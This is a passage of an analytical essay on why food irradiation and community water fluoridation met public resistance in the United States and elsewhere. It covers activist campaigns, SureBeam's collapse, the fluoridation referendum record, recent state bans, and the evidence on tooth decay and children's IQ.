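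Food & Water also approached Whitney's potential customers directly. By August 1991 it had collected statements from the 13 largest US poultry producers promising not to use irradiation. It planned to picket the first supermarkets to sell irradiated food. Whitney would not name his clients, saying opponents would harass them.

Each promise helped the group put pressure on the next company. In *Avoiding the Irradiation Minefield*, Delmont (1994) made Food & Water's case in the meat industry's trade press. He told meat companies that Florida's growers and the big poultry firms had already rejected irradiation, and that its promoters had turned to the meat industry only as a last resort. Customers, he added, would always understand that "only dirty meat is in need of radiation treatment". The argument was shrewd because advertising irradiated meat would remind shoppers that raw meat carries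 dangerous bacteria.

In 1996 Food & Water turned to Hormel, one of the largest US food processors, after the company attended a symposium on irradiation and would not reveal its policy. *Food Irradiation?*, an alert to the group's supporters, gave Hormel's telephone number and asked people to demand an official policy rejecting the technology. Telephoning companies was the main role shoppers had in this campaign. The alert said other processors would "follow the leader" if Hormel adopted irradiation.

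A threat like this can work even if few people would join a boycott. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of food a year at a 10 per cent profit margin and expects irradiation to add $1 million to its profits. Losing 1 per cent of its existing sales would cancel that gain. The company would also struggle to win new customers by going first, because people can't tell when irradiation has saved them from food poisoning. One poultry processor told Sojourners, a Christian magazine, "We want to do it, but we want to be second."

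Quaker Oats's experience also gave other companies reason to worry. After it used irradiated mushroom pieces in its Rice-a-Roni dishes, another campaign group demanded a recall. According to The Holmes Report, a public relations trade publication, Quaker later pledged not to sell irradiated food, as did Heinz. The publication's 1993 article reported that many food firms privately wanted to use irradiation but none wanted to defend it in public.

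Food & Water may not have changed many decisions, since a company that never wanted to irradiate food could promise not to without changing its plans. A spokesman for the National Broiler Council, which represented chicken producers, said irradiation did nothing that normal cooking didn't do, and that the industry had little interest in it. ConAgra, one of the companies that had made the promise, gave financial reasons for not irradiating.

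The boycott was also a weak test of whether shoppers would reject irradiated food. Protesters were waiting when the first irradiated strawberries reached a North Miami Beach supermarket in January 1992 (Meadows, 1992), but the fruit sold well. Colby had predicted that the plant would be out of business by that spring. It was still running about ten years later, as Food Technology Service, and treating spices and packaging as well as fresh produce.

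### Why did irradiated beef fail?

The case for irradiation was strongest for ground beef, because grinding spreads bacteria from the surface through the meat, where light cooking may not kill them. In early 1993, hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain infected more than 700 people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. In August 1997, Hudson Foods recalled 25 million pounds of ground beef because of the same bacterium. The FDA approved irradiation of red meat that December.

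Huisken Meats, a Minnesota company, put irradiated beef patties on sale in May 2000. SureBeam, which belonged to the defence contractor Titan, treated them with electron beams in Sioux City, Iowa, at a plant that had cost $10 million, according to Food Engineering. The number of supermarkets selling irradiated ground beef rose from 84 in May 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2003.

Few of those supermarkets sold much of it. SureBeam had signed exclusive contracts with companies that controlled 85 per cent of US ground beef production capacity. It expected these companies to promote the product, but they only filled the orders they received. SureBeam had built several more plants by then, but it used less than 5 per cent of its capacity. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2004. These details come from IFT's *Food Irradiation Future Still Bright*, an article by Dennis Olson, a former SureBeam vice-president.

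David Robertson, in the trade publication just-food, blamed SureBeam's collapse on a dispute with its new auditors, who questioned how it had recorded two sales to foreign customers. SureBeam dismissed the auditors, and its accounts were then late. Nasdaq delisted its shares, and Titan refused to forgive a $25 million debt. The dispute explains why SureBeam failed when it did, but the company was already in serious trouble because so many of its machines were idle.

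Olson blamed overexpansion and insisted that demand was healthy, citing growth of at least 30 per cent a year in SureBeam's business. But in The National Provisioner's *Meat Irradiation Down…but not Out* (2004), he also said that all of SureBeam's work would have filled less than half of one plant. That is little business after more than three years on the market, especially with contracts covering most of the industry. In the same article Brian Dalziel, who headed a company that made irradiation machines, said his research showed that consumers were "apathetic" and would neither seek out nor avoid irradiated food. His opinion deserves some weight because he had a commercial reason to say that shoppers wanted it.

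SureBeam's failure made irradiated beef harder to supply. Fresh ground beef spoils within days, and many Midwestern companies then had to send it to Florida or Pennsylvania for treatment. By June 2004 the number of supermarkets stocking irradiated beef had fallen to about 3,200. The Pennsylvania plant shut after about 18 months because its parent company left the business, according to IFT's *Food Irradiation Update*. Sadex bought SureBeam's Sioux City plant and kept it running, but by about 2011 two-thirds of the food it treated was for pets.

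School lunches could have provided steady demand. This kind of *E. coli* is especially dangerous to young children, and in 2002 Congress stopped the Department of Agriculture from banning irradiated food in the national school lunch programme. But the GAO reported that no school ever received irradiated beef, and department officials gave cost as the main reason. The department also delayed orders until January 2004, after schools had placed their orders for the rest of the school year, and SureBeam went bankrupt that same month.

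Irradiation was expensive partly because it took place far from where food was processed. An irradiator cost at least $2 million, and often several times that. In 2010 the GAO knew of none at a plant that also processed food, and only four US facilities treated foods other than spices. A dairy, by contrast, could install pasteurising equipment in its own building.

### Why did spices and imported fruit do better?

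Spices suited irradiation much better than meat did. They are light, valuable and slow to spoil, so a detour to an irradiation plant adds little to their cost. Plants that sterilised medical supplies could also treat spices, so nobody had to build a new industry. The usual alternative was ethylene oxide, a gas the Environmental Protection Agency considers a probable human carcinogen, and many processors switched to irradiation to avoid it.

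Most irradiated spices go into processed foods, where US rules do not require the ingredient list to mention the treatment. Spice companies often use steam instead for jars sold directly to shoppers, which would need a label disclosing irradiation. Spices therefore show that irradiation can succeed commercially, but they provide little evidence of whether shoppers would choose it.

Imported fruit is better evidence, because it usually carries a label. The fruit is irradiated to stop insects from reaching American farms. US quarantine rules had kept out mangoes from India and mangosteens from Thailand, and irradiation let importers bring them in legally. Some specialty mangoes cannot survive the alternative treatment, a hot-water bath. Shoppers who want these mangoes have to accept irradiation, while hamburger buyers can get the untreated meat beside the irradiated kind for less.

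Fruit importers were also selling something their customers could see and taste. Irradiated beef offered a lower risk of an illness that most buyers did not expect to get. That was probably more valuable to society than a better choice of mangoes, but harder to sell.

The available figures show how far the products have diverged:

| Food | Period | Approximate quantity | Where the figure comes from |
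|---|---|---|---|
| Spices, United States | Around 2011 | 80,000 tonnes a year | An adviser to Steris, an irradiation company |
| Fruit and vegetables, United States | Around 2011 | 14,000 to 16,000 tonnes a year | Eustice and Bruhn |
| Ground beef and poultry, United States | 2011 | 7,000 to 8,000 tonnes | The Florida irradiation plant |
| All food, Asia | 2010 | 285,000 tonnes | A survey by Japanese researchers |
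| All food, European Union | 2022 to 2023 | 2,100 tonnes a year | Reports from member states |

The American figures are old and uncertain. The GAO found no comprehensive US statistics, so estimates depend on companies that sell irradiation and on advocates such as Eustice. The GAO's spice figure was lower, at almost 88 million pounds (40,000 tonnes) in 2008, but it covered only two companies. The meat estimate is consistent with the market share given by Food Safety News, since Americans eat roughly 11 million tonnes of beef a year.

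China accounted for most of the Asian total. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU legal framework on food irradiation* (2021) describes world use as growing quickly, especially in China and the United States, and puts the EU's share at less than 1 per cent.

European use has been shrinking. *Use of food irradiation in Europe drops again* (Whitworth, 2025) reports that EU countries irradiated about 9,300 tonnes of food in 2010, but only about 4,200 tonnes in 2022 and 2023 combined. Frozen frog legs are the largest product and made up 76 per cent of the total in 2020 and 2021. Belgium treats most of the food. Herbs and spices are the only category that every EU country must allow. EU companies have not used irradiation against insects in fruit, which has been its main source of growth elsewhere.

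### Were companies right to expect a backlash?

The European Commission attributed the decline of food irradiation in the EU largely to labelling rules and a widespread belief among businesses that customers would reject irradiated food. But it found no evidence that customers had done so. Its evidence about business opinion was also limited, because only five food business representatives completed the main survey and most of the other information came from irradiation companies and national authorities. Many food businesses did not want their names associated with the subject, even in a consultation.

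The American evidence suggests that companies overestimated shoppers' hostility to irradiated food and that one, SureBeam, overestimated their enthusiasm. *Consumers Reject Irradiated Meat in Florida* (2000), a report by Public Citizen, which opposed irradiation, described two grocers that dropped irradiated meat within days because so little sold. Public Citizen called this a rejection of irradiation, but poor sales could equally mean that shoppers saw no reason to pay more. Thousands of other shops kept stocking irradiated beef for years, which would be surprising if it had driven their customers away.

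The association with nuclear technology probably made irradiated food harder to sell. Nancy Glick, a public relations executive quoted in The Holmes Report, said nobody planning a launch would pick the word "irradiation" or "have its chief proponent be a company called Vindicator". SureBeam's machines contained no radioactive material, but its beef still sold poorly. The word on the label was much the same, so a nuclear stigma may still have put buyers off, which suggests that changing the technology was not enough to remove it.

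Activism explains the early 1990s better than the years after 2000. Food & Water's campaign gave large poultry and meat companies a good reason to wait, and Maine, New York and New Jersey banned or suspended sales of irradiated food. But by 2003, irradiated beef was in thousands of supermarkets and still had few committed buyers. If the campaign had been the main obstacle, sales should have grown much faster once so many retailers ignored it.

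Weak demand and high cost better explain why irradiated beef later failed, and each made the other worse. Low sales could support only a few plants, so companies had to ship meat long distances, which raised the price of a product shoppers already had little reason to choose. Activists may have helped start this cycle by discouraging the large companies that could have afforded to build irradiators in their own plants. There is no way to know how many would have built them, because chicken producers were already saying that cooking was enough.

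## Why does fluoridation lose votes?

Water fluoridation began as an experiment in Grand Rapids, Michigan, where workers started adding powdered sodium fluoride to the city's water on 25 January 1945 (Distillations, *Pipe Dreams*, 2011). Researchers planned to compare children's teeth there with those in nearby Muskegon, where they would add no fluoride. In early January, before workers had added any fluoride, some Grand Rapids residents complained of rashes and weight gain.

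The experiment was meant to run for 15 years, but ProPublica reports that Muskegon withdrew after six because its officials felt they could no longer deny fluoride to the town's children. By then some Wisconsin dentists were urging every town to fluoridate. In *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (2001) writes that the US Public Health Service at first wanted to wait for ten years of results, but recommended fluoridation nationwide in 1950. He thinks this was reckless. The safety evidence consisted of crude comparisons between towns with different natural fluoride levels, and examinations of children in one city who had drunk the treated water for three or four years.

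Conservative groups in Wisconsin protested against fluoridation almost immediately. They pointed out that fluoride was a rat poison at higher doses, and they called fluoridation "mass medication" and a step towards socialism. In many states, opponents could also put the question on a local ballot, which critics of chlorine and pasteurisation could rarely do.

### How often did it lose?

Fluoridation lost 59 per cent of the 1,009 referendums that American communities held between 1950 and 1967. That figure comes from Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research on fluoridation campaigns under a CDC contract. They also found that in later years fluoridation did much better when a council or health board decided.

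| Period | Fluoridation's record in popular votes | Its record with councils and boards |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1967 | Won 41% of 1,009 | – |
| 1980–1988 | Won 36% of 150 | Won about 75% |
| 1989–1994 | Won 59% of 32 | – |
| 2000 | Won 9 of 23 | Won 10 of 11 |

These figures probably exaggerate how much difference a popular vote makes. A council that faces no opposition can approve fluoridation itself, whereas a council under pressure often passes the decision to voters. Referendums are therefore more common in places where fluoridation already faced opposition.

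Fluoridation spread despite losing most referendums. About half of Americans had fluoridated water by 1975 and about two thirds by 2000. KFF Health News' *It's In The Water* gives a later CDC figure of about 74 per cent. Large cities account for much of this spread. In 2000 fluoridation lost most ballots but won in San Antonio and in the county that includes Las Vegas. The American Dental Association (2025) counted 45 of the 50 largest US cities as fluoridated, with Portland, Oregon, the largest exception.

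In Portland, fluoridation lost despite strong official support. The city council voted 5–0 in September 2012 to add fluoride, according to High Country News' *Don't drink the water*. Health groups and many of the city's communities of colour backed the plan, and its supporters raised three times as much money as its opponents. In May 2013 voters rejected the plan by 60 per cent to 40. Respectful Insolence's *Score one for the antiscience cranks in Portland on fluoridation* (2013) called the result a victory for pseudoscience.

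### Were voters alienated, or confused?

Most early researchers assumed that fluoridation was a good idea and tried to work out why voters disagreed. A popular theory was alienation, the idea that people who felt powerless voted against fluoridation to hit back at scientists, officials and other powerful groups. Researchers supported this theory with attitude surveys, interviews with opposition leaders and readings of their pamphlets.

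The evidence for alienation was weak. The surveys were small, and the pamphlet writers were unlikely to be typical of no voters. The sociologist Brian Martin also points out in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (1989) that alienation cannot explain why opinion moved so much during campaigns. Before a campaign, polls often found large majorities for fluoridation in towns that then voted against it, and people are unlikely to have become alienated from society in a few weeks.

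The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky proposed a different explanation in 1968. He thought the campaigns confused voters. Each side presented apparent experts, and most voters couldn't tell that the American Dental Association carried more authority than, say, the American Academy of Nutrition. They could see only that experts disagreed about safety. Voting no then looked like the cautious choice, since it avoided any possible harm and left people free to use fluoride in other ways. Sapolsky concluded that fluoridation seemed to confirm "the inappropriateness of direct citizen involvement in policy-making".

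Newspapers may have added to the confusion. *Helpful Lessons from CWF Referenda*, from the pro-fluoridation campaign I Like My Teeth, describes a study of more than 200 local articles and editorials spanning 57 years. Coverage generally balanced arguments for and against, although nearly all the major dental and medical bodies supported fluoridation. The page also describes a study of more than 900 voting precincts in three large cities, which found more support for fluoridation where health literacy was higher. This fits Sapolsky's theory, but precincts with high health literacy probably differ in other ways, such as income and trust in doctors.

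The confusion theory doesn't explain why some opposition campaigns raise enough doubt to win while others fail. Martin also criticises most social scientists who studied the controversy, though not Sapolsky, for overlooking the qualified scientists and doctors who opposed fluoridation. In 1960 a researcher named Sutton examined the classic North American trials and found significant flaws in the methods of every one, but Martin found no social scientist studying the controversy who had cited him. Voters who thought experts disagreed were therefore right, though they may not have realised how few experts opposed fluoridation.

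### How much did organised opponents matter?

Supporters of fluoridation tend to blame lost votes on the campaigns against it. The American Dental Association says defeats usually happen when a small, vocal and well-organised group frightens and confuses voters. Opponents have adapted their claims to the fears of the time. Chadwick and colleagues describe claims linking fluoridation to communism in the 1950s, pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, wrinkles in the 1980s and weakened immunity in the 1990s, when many people were afraid of AIDS.

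Opponents also put dentists in an awkward position by inviting them to debate. Accepting could suggest that the two sides had equal scientific support, but refusing could look evasive. Before several Utah communities voted in 2000, a prominent opponent named Connett debated 24 empty chairs, which stood for the health experts who had not come, according to Salon's *The tooth will out* (2000).

Organisation must matter to some extent, because somebody has to collect signatures and persuade people to vote. But Portland's opponents won easily with far less money. Opponents of fluoridation now make the same complaint about its supporters. *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down* (Terrell, 2026), in the conservative magazine The New American, blames "well-organized opposition" from dental and public health groups for weakening or killing bills against fluoridation. Both sides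 have an incentive to blame their defeats on the other side's tactics rather than on their own arguments.

Another theory, which political scientists call the community conflict model, is that fluoridation loses when local leaders stop defending it. As Chadwick and colleagues describe it, an established group persuades politicians to put fluoridation on the ballot, which brings in new groups that see it as a threat to their values. The campaign turns nasty, and the mayor and other leading supporters go quiet to avoid trouble. Voters take the silence as a sign that something is wrong with the proposal. The model explains why an early majority collapses in some towns and not others, but it fits Portland badly because the proposal there still had prominent backers and plenty of money.

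### What did the comparison of 700 cities find?

In *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal gathered information on how more than 700 cities had handled fluoridation. Because they included cities where officials had made the decision, they could also ask why the question went to voters in some places and not in others.

The three researchers found that the form of local government made a large difference. Cities with partisan elections were more likely to adopt fluoridation, usually without a referendum. In cities with nonpartisan elections, residents had more ways to take part in decisions and politicians had no party to protect them, so a controversial proposal like fluoridation was more likely to end up on the ballot, where it usually lost. They concluded that broad popular participation "spells defeat to fluoridation".

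The study also complicated the idea that opponents were ignorant. Surveys had tended to find more support among educated individuals, but middle-class cities were less likely to adopt fluoridation than poor or very wealthy ones. Crain and Rosenthal argued that middle-class residents were easier to mobilise and more likely to insist on a referendum, so a city with many educated supporters could still give a determined minority more chances to stop the plan. In very wealthy cities, so many people already took part regularly in local affairs that politics was more stable.

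This is better evidence than the alienation surveys because it covers hundreds of cities and compares different ways of making the decision. It can't prove that the rules caused the result, since cities with nonpartisan elections may have differed in other ways. It also explains how opponents got their chance, but not why they opposed fluoridation. Sapolsky's theory helps explain their opposition and fits well with this evidence. In a referendum, thousands of people with little time to study the subject must judge a dispute between experts, whereas a council can ask the health department and follow its advice.

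### Is fluoridation medication without consent?

Since the first protests in Wisconsin, opponents have argued that fluoridation treats people without their consent, an objection that doesn't depend on fluoride being harmful. Unlike chlorine, which makes water safe to drink, fluoride is added to change the drinker's teeth. A dentist would need an adult's agreement to do that. The dentist would also know the patient's history and could choose the dose, but the amount of fluoride people get from the tap depends on how much they drink.

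The usual reason for overriding individual choice in public health is to protect other people, for example from an infectious disease, but someone who refuses fluoride doesn't give their neighbours tooth decay. People who want fluoride can also get it from toothpaste, so a town can offer the benefit without treating everyone. A majority vote doesn't remove the objection, because people can't consent to treatment on their neighbours' behalf. A campaigner quoted by Salon said that the only other places where anyone could force medication on people were prisons and mental health institutions.

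Supporters reply that utilities only adjust the level of a mineral that water already contains, that nobody has to drink from the tap, and that American courts have upheld fluoridation. These replies are only partly convincing. Arsenic also occurs naturally in water, but that wouldn't justify adding more. Avoiding fluoride takes money and effort, and court rulings that fluoridation is constitutional don't show that it is fair.

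The reply about children is stronger. Young children can't give meaningful consent to any treatment, so leaving fluoride to individual choice means leaving it to their parents, some of whom can't afford a dentist. Margherita Fontana, a dentistry professor at the University of Michigan, told ProPublica that young children and poor people are among those most at risk when a town stops fluoridating. Because residents share a water supply, some will be overruled whatever the town does. If it stops, those who wanted fluoridated water lose it without their consent. But fluoride toothpaste costs them less than a filter would cost neighbours who object to fluoride, so fluoridation places the heavier burden on objectors. How far the benefit to children justifies that burden depends on how much decay fluoridation still prevents now that most people use fluoride toothpaste.

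Consent cannot fully explain the lost votes. Folic acid is also added to flour to change the body of the person who eats it, and opponents in New Zealand called it mass medication too, but the United States has required it since 1998 with no comparable series of local votes. But the method does seem to matter. Several countries in Europe and Latin America put fluoride in table salt, which shoppers can choose not to buy, and Mazur writes that this seems to cause less dissent.

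### Why are officials now ending fluoridation?

Fluoridation's supporters used to prefer dealing with officials. But state legislatures and local councils have made many of the best-known recent decisions to end it. In March 2025 Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation, and Florida followed in May. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "basically forced medication". The state's law bans it through a rule about water additives and doesn't contain the word "fluoride", according to ADA News' *Florida second state to ban community water fluoridation*.

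A statewide ban is hard to reconcile with the argument for choice, because towns that want fluoridation can no longer have it. Utah tried to address this by letting pharmacists prescribe fluoride (MultiState, 2025). But according to IADR's *Fluoride Policy Tracker* (2026), the FDA announced steps in October 2025 to restrict prescription fluoride supplements for children under three, which made this alternative harder to get for some of the children who might need it.

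Officials were easier to persuade in earlier decades partly because nearly all the health authorities they consulted supported fluoridation. Now health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. opposes it, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it poses an unreasonable risk. Stuart Cooper, director of the opposition group Fluoride Action Network, told ProPublica that he used to have to call legislators and councillors, but that they now call him.

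The pandemic also gave some officials a new reason to reconsider fluoridation. Commissioners in Collier County, Florida, decided in 2016 to keep fluoride in the water. KFF Health News reports that they unanimously reversed that decision after the county responded to covid-19 by passing a "Health Freedom Bill of Rights" in 2023.

The Fluoride Action Network counted 62 communities, with more than nine million people in total, that ended, suspended or prevented fluoridation between September 2024 and April 2025. The count is hard to interpret because it includes places that never had fluoridation and decided not to start.

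Local decisions about fluoridation often begin with a practical problem. In Grayling, Michigan, the city manager began to question fluoridation when the additive needed reordering. In May 2025 the council voted 4–0 to stop, without consulting residents or health experts, and the town returned six unopened barrels to the supplier. Lincoln County, North Carolina, faced an expensive repair to broken equipment, according to UNC Media Hub's *Fluoride fears spread across the country, North Carolina isn’t exempt*.

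Nearby Davie County had several reasons to stop. The Davie County Board of Commissioners' *A Resolution Directing the Discontinuation of Community Water Fluoridation* (2026), adopted on 3 August, cites residents' health concerns, the safety of workers who handle the chemicals, cost and individual choice. WHQR's *Davie to stop fluoridating water amid war-related supply concerns* (2026) reports that the county's supplier also could not find a replacement for an Israeli manufacturer that had left the US market after losing much of its workforce to military service.

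Chlorine can run short too, but a utility that must disinfect its water has to find more. Where fluoridation is optional, a town can reconsider it whenever a pump breaks or a bill arrives. Supporters have to win every time, because one loss ends fluoridation until somebody persuades the town to restart it.

In September 2026 the council in Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 to stop fluoridating the city's water. Members in favour of stopping said the city should not force fluoride on residents (Charniak, 2026, *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*).

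Residents sometimes learn of these decisions only afterwards. In Broadway, Virginia, a notice on the water bill told people that fluoridation would end in August 2026 (Hagi, 2026, *Broadway to be third Virginia town to stop fluoridating water*). Grayling posted its notice online ten weeks after fluoridation had stopped. Missouri has a stricter rule that requires water systems to tell customers at least 90 days before any vote on changing fluoridation. A water district in High Ridge, Missouri, has announced that it will stop fluoridating in January 2027 (Stetina, *High Ridge water district to cease fluoridation*).

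### Have any states moved the other way?

Most attempts to follow Utah and Florida in banning fluoridation have struggled. Lawmakers in at least 21 states introduced bills in 2025 to ban fluoridation or weaken the rules that support it. Louisiana's proposed ban failed in a House committee, though the Louisiana Dental Association (2026) reports a new bill for the 2026 session. In Tennessee, where fluoridated water reaches about six million people, a ban failed in committee 5–4. A similar bill had lost 6–3 the year before, according to Azimipour, writing for the American Dental Hygienists' Association. In August 2026, CareQuest (2026), an oral health organisation that supports fluoridation, mentioned only Utah and Florida as having enacted bans.

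Connecticut has gone in the opposite direction. Its governor signed a law requiring the state to keep fluoride at existing levels, CBS News' *Arkansas one of several states weighing fluoride ban* reports. A change in federal advice would therefore not automatically lower the amount in Connecticut's water. New Jersey lawmakers have considered the Public Water Supply Fluoridation Act, a bill listed in Becker's Dental's *Where water fluoridation legislation stands across 12 states*, which would expand fluoridation in a state where most people don't have it. In Congress, Representative Lois Frankel of Florida introduced a resolution in February 2026 praising fluoridation as safe and effective, but it would not require any town to fluoridate.

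Fluoridation was not among the local issues that drew the most attention in the elections of 3 November 2026. A roundup on the election website Ballotpedia, *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), highlighted measures on data centres, ranked-choice voting, surveillance cameras and foie gras.

### How can a popular measure lose?

A poll counts everyone's opinion equally, but a local vote favours the side whose supporters care enough to turn out. Suppose 6,000 of a town's 10,000 adults mildly favour fluoridation, 2,500 oppose it and the rest have no opinion. If a fifth of the supporters and three fifths of the opponents vote, fluoridation loses by 1,500 to 1,200, although nobody has changed their mind. This can easily happen in a special election, where turnout is often low.

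People also change their minds. If a town starts out 60 to 40 in favour and everyone votes, opponents need to win over slightly more than one supporter in six. Ballot questions make this easier because they carry no party label to guide voters. Chadwick and colleagues cite an international study that found opinion about 50 per cent more volatile in referendum campaigns than in other elections. But the polls that first showed majorities for fluoridation collapsing are mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, so we can't tell from them how large the swing would be now.

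Councils can also misjudge what residents want, because people who are content with their water have little reason to say so. Grayling's water operator said he got only occasional feedback about fluoride, with negative comments outnumbering positive ones in recent years. After the council voted to stop, one of its members said he had heard nothing negative about the decision. Residents who say nothing may approve, not care or not have noticed.

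Some voters do object once they know that fluoridation has stopped. After Pinellas County, Florida, ended it, voters replaced two commissioners with challengers who had promised to support bringing it back, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Battles over water fluoridation spread across the country*. Calgary, in Canada, stopped in 2011, partly to avoid expensive repairs. Researchers later found that its children had significantly more cavities than children in Edmonton, which had kept fluoridation. In 2021, 62 per cent of Calgary's voters supported restoring it. Unlike voters in the early American referendums, they had a local comparison that made the benefit visible. Restarting took several years and cost more than 28 million Canadian dollars.

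## Were the experts right?

Calgary's voters had good evidence that ending fluoridation had harmed children's teeth. Seven years after the city stopped, Lindsay McLaren and colleagues found decay in the baby teeth of 65 per cent of its seven-year-olds, compared with 55 per cent in Edmonton. Juneau, Alaska, stopped fluoridating in 2007. Jennifer Meyer and colleagues compared dental claims for low-income children there in 2003 and 2012, and found that the odds of a child under seven needing treatment for decay were about half as high in 2003. The Juneau evidence is weaker because the study had no comparison town and other things may have changed in nine years.

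### How much decay does fluoridation prevent now?

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. The reviewers found only two studies since 1975 that tracked decay in children's baby teeth after an area started fluoridating its water and compared it with decay elsewhere. From these, the reviewers estimated that fluoridation spared each child, on average, about a quarter of a decayed, missing or filled tooth, though the margin of error just included no benefit. In studies from 1975 or earlier, the figure was 2.1 teeth.

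The older figure may well have been right for its time. Fluoride toothpaste became common in the 1970s, and it gives most children much of the protection that once came only from fluoridated water. The early supporters were right that fluoridation worked, but later supporters were slow to say how much the benefit had shrunk.

The American Dental Association still says that fluoridation reduces decay by more than 25 per cent, a figure repeated in ADA News' *EPA initiates accelerated review of fluoride in drinking water*. If children average one decayed tooth each, preventing a quarter of a tooth per child is a 25 per cent reduction, though the percentage sounds far more impressive. Small averages also add up across a large population. Choi and Simon (2025) used a computer model to estimate that ending fluoridation across the United States would cause 25.4 million more decayed teeth within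 five years, or about one for every three children.

The Cochrane reviewers could not tell whether fluoridation narrows the gap in tooth decay between rich and poor children. The strongest reply to the objection about consent depends on this effect, which is plausible but less well supported than supporters of fluoridation usually suggest.

Experts have always acknowledged that fluoridation also has a side effect. Too much fluoride while teeth are forming causes dental fluorosis, which ranges from faint white marks to pitted enamel. An earlier Cochrane review, from 2015, estimated that at 0.7 milligrams per litre about 12 per cent of people would have fluorosis noticeable enough to bother them. That year the US Public Health Service lowered its recommended level to 0.7, from a range of 0.7 to 1.2, partly because people were getting fluoride from many other sources.

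### Does fluoride lower children's IQ?

The more serious question is whether fluoride affects the developing brain. The US government's main review of the evidence is the National Toxicology Program's *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024). It found that higher fluoride exposure, such as from water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, is associated with lower IQ in children. The finding was rated "moderate" confidence, the second-highest of four levels. That concentration is about twice the US target for fluoridated water and equals the WHO guideline limit.

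The National Toxicology Program's summary page, *Fluoride Exposure*, adds that there were too few data to tell whether 0.7 milligrams per litre affects IQ. The reviewers found no evidence of harm to adults' thinking. They did not establish that fluoride caused the lower scores, estimate how many points a child might lose, or weigh any harm against the dental benefit.

An earlier draft by the National Toxicology Program included a step to formally classify fluoride as a hazard. A committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine said the draft fell short of "a clear and convincing argument" for its conclusions, and the program dropped the step in response.

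Some of the same scientists then pooled the results of 74 studies in *Fluoride Exposure and Children’s IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, 2025). Of these studies, 45 came from China and none from the United States. They rated 52 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, for example because the researchers had not properly accounted for other differences between the children. The table gives their estimates of how IQ changes with each extra milligram of fluoride per litre of drinking water, converted to the usual IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points.

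| Fluoride in water | All studies | Studies with low risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 mg/L | −3.3 (−4.1 to −2.6) | −3.5 (−5.1 to −1.7) |
| Below 2 mg/L | −2.7 (−6.0 to +0.5) | −5.0 (−8.0 to −2.0) |
| Below 1.5 mg/L | +0.8 (−5.4 to +6.8) | −4.8 (−13.7 to +3.9) |

The bottom row matters most for fluoridation, but it is too imprecise to be of much use. The low-bias estimate of −4.8 points rests on three studies with 879 children, and its range runs from a very large loss to a modest gain. Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025) reply to critics in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ* that the better studies still showed lower IQ at fluoride levels below 1.5 milligrams per litre. The direction of the estimate supports them, but a result this uncertain could easily be due to chance.

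Critics of fluoridation have better support from studies that measured fluoride in urine, which reflects every source and not just water. Among children with less than 1.5 milligrams per litre in their urine, each extra milligram per litre was associated with an IQ about 1.2 points lower, a barely statistically significant result. Critics also point out that 19 of the 22 better studies found lower IQ with more fluoride, and it would be surprising for so many to agree by chance.

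But the results differ sharply between countries. Chinese studies that compared groups of children found a gap equal to about six IQ points between high and low exposure, while those from Canada and New Zealand, where many towns fluoridate their water, found almost none. Studies that measured individual exposure are harder to interpret. A well-known Canadian study by Rivka Green and colleagues (2019) linked fluoride in pregnant women's urine to lower IQ in boys but not in girls. In a Spanish study described in the *International fluoride symposium* report, boys scored higher at age four when their mothers had more fluoride. Fluoride is unlikely to have opposite effects on boys in the two countries, so at least one of these results is probably a fluke or reflects something else about the families.

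### What do the American studies show?

Robert Warren, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, began studying fluoride and IQ after hearing the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promote research on the subject, according to Science News' *Fluoride in U.S. drinking water does not reduce IQ*. In *Childhood fluoride exposure and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2025) studied a nationally representative group of American high school students. Those who grew up with recommended fluoride levels did slightly better on school tests, but the advantage had faded by about age 60. Fluoride probably didn't cause the higher scores. Towns that fluoridate may have had better schools or richer families, and the researchers couldn't fully adjust for these differences.

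A second study, *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course* (Warren, Rumore and colleagues, 2026), used actual IQ scores. It followed 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those who had grown up with fluoridated water scored no worse at 16, or in tests between the ages of 53 and 80. Only two of the 45 main comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

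This study is reassuring about childhood exposure but provides less evidence about exposure during pregnancy. The students were born around 1939, before any city had started fluoridating, so the only ones exposed from birth were those whose water was naturally high in fluoride. The researchers counted students as exposed from birth if a single untreated well in their county had enough fluoride, but many of those students probably drank other water. If fluoride causes harm before birth, this study could easily miss it.

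The best American evidence on fluoride in pregnancy is less comforting. In August, the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) announced the results of a study of 2,514 children by Katrina Simon and colleagues, who matched each mother's address during pregnancy to fluoride records for the local water. Above 0.675 milligrams per litre, each additional 0.5 milligrams per litre was associated with a 3.36-point lower score on tests of "fluid" cognition, such as memory and problem-solving. The study found no such link for vocabulary.

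That threshold is close to the US target, but the implied effect at the target is tiny. Going from 0.675 to 0.7 milligrams per litre would lower a child's score by less than 0.2 points, too little for anyone to notice. At 1.5 milligrams per litre, the same slope implies a loss of more than five points, which would matter a great deal.

The threshold is also uncertain. AEGIS Dental Network's *Prenatal fluoride exposure may be linked to lower fluid reasoning* reports that in another version of the analysis, the link was statistically significant only above about 1.1 milligrams per litre. The link weakened when the researchers corrected for the kinds of families who took part. They also didn't know how much tap water the mothers drank, and some may have drunk mostly bottled water.

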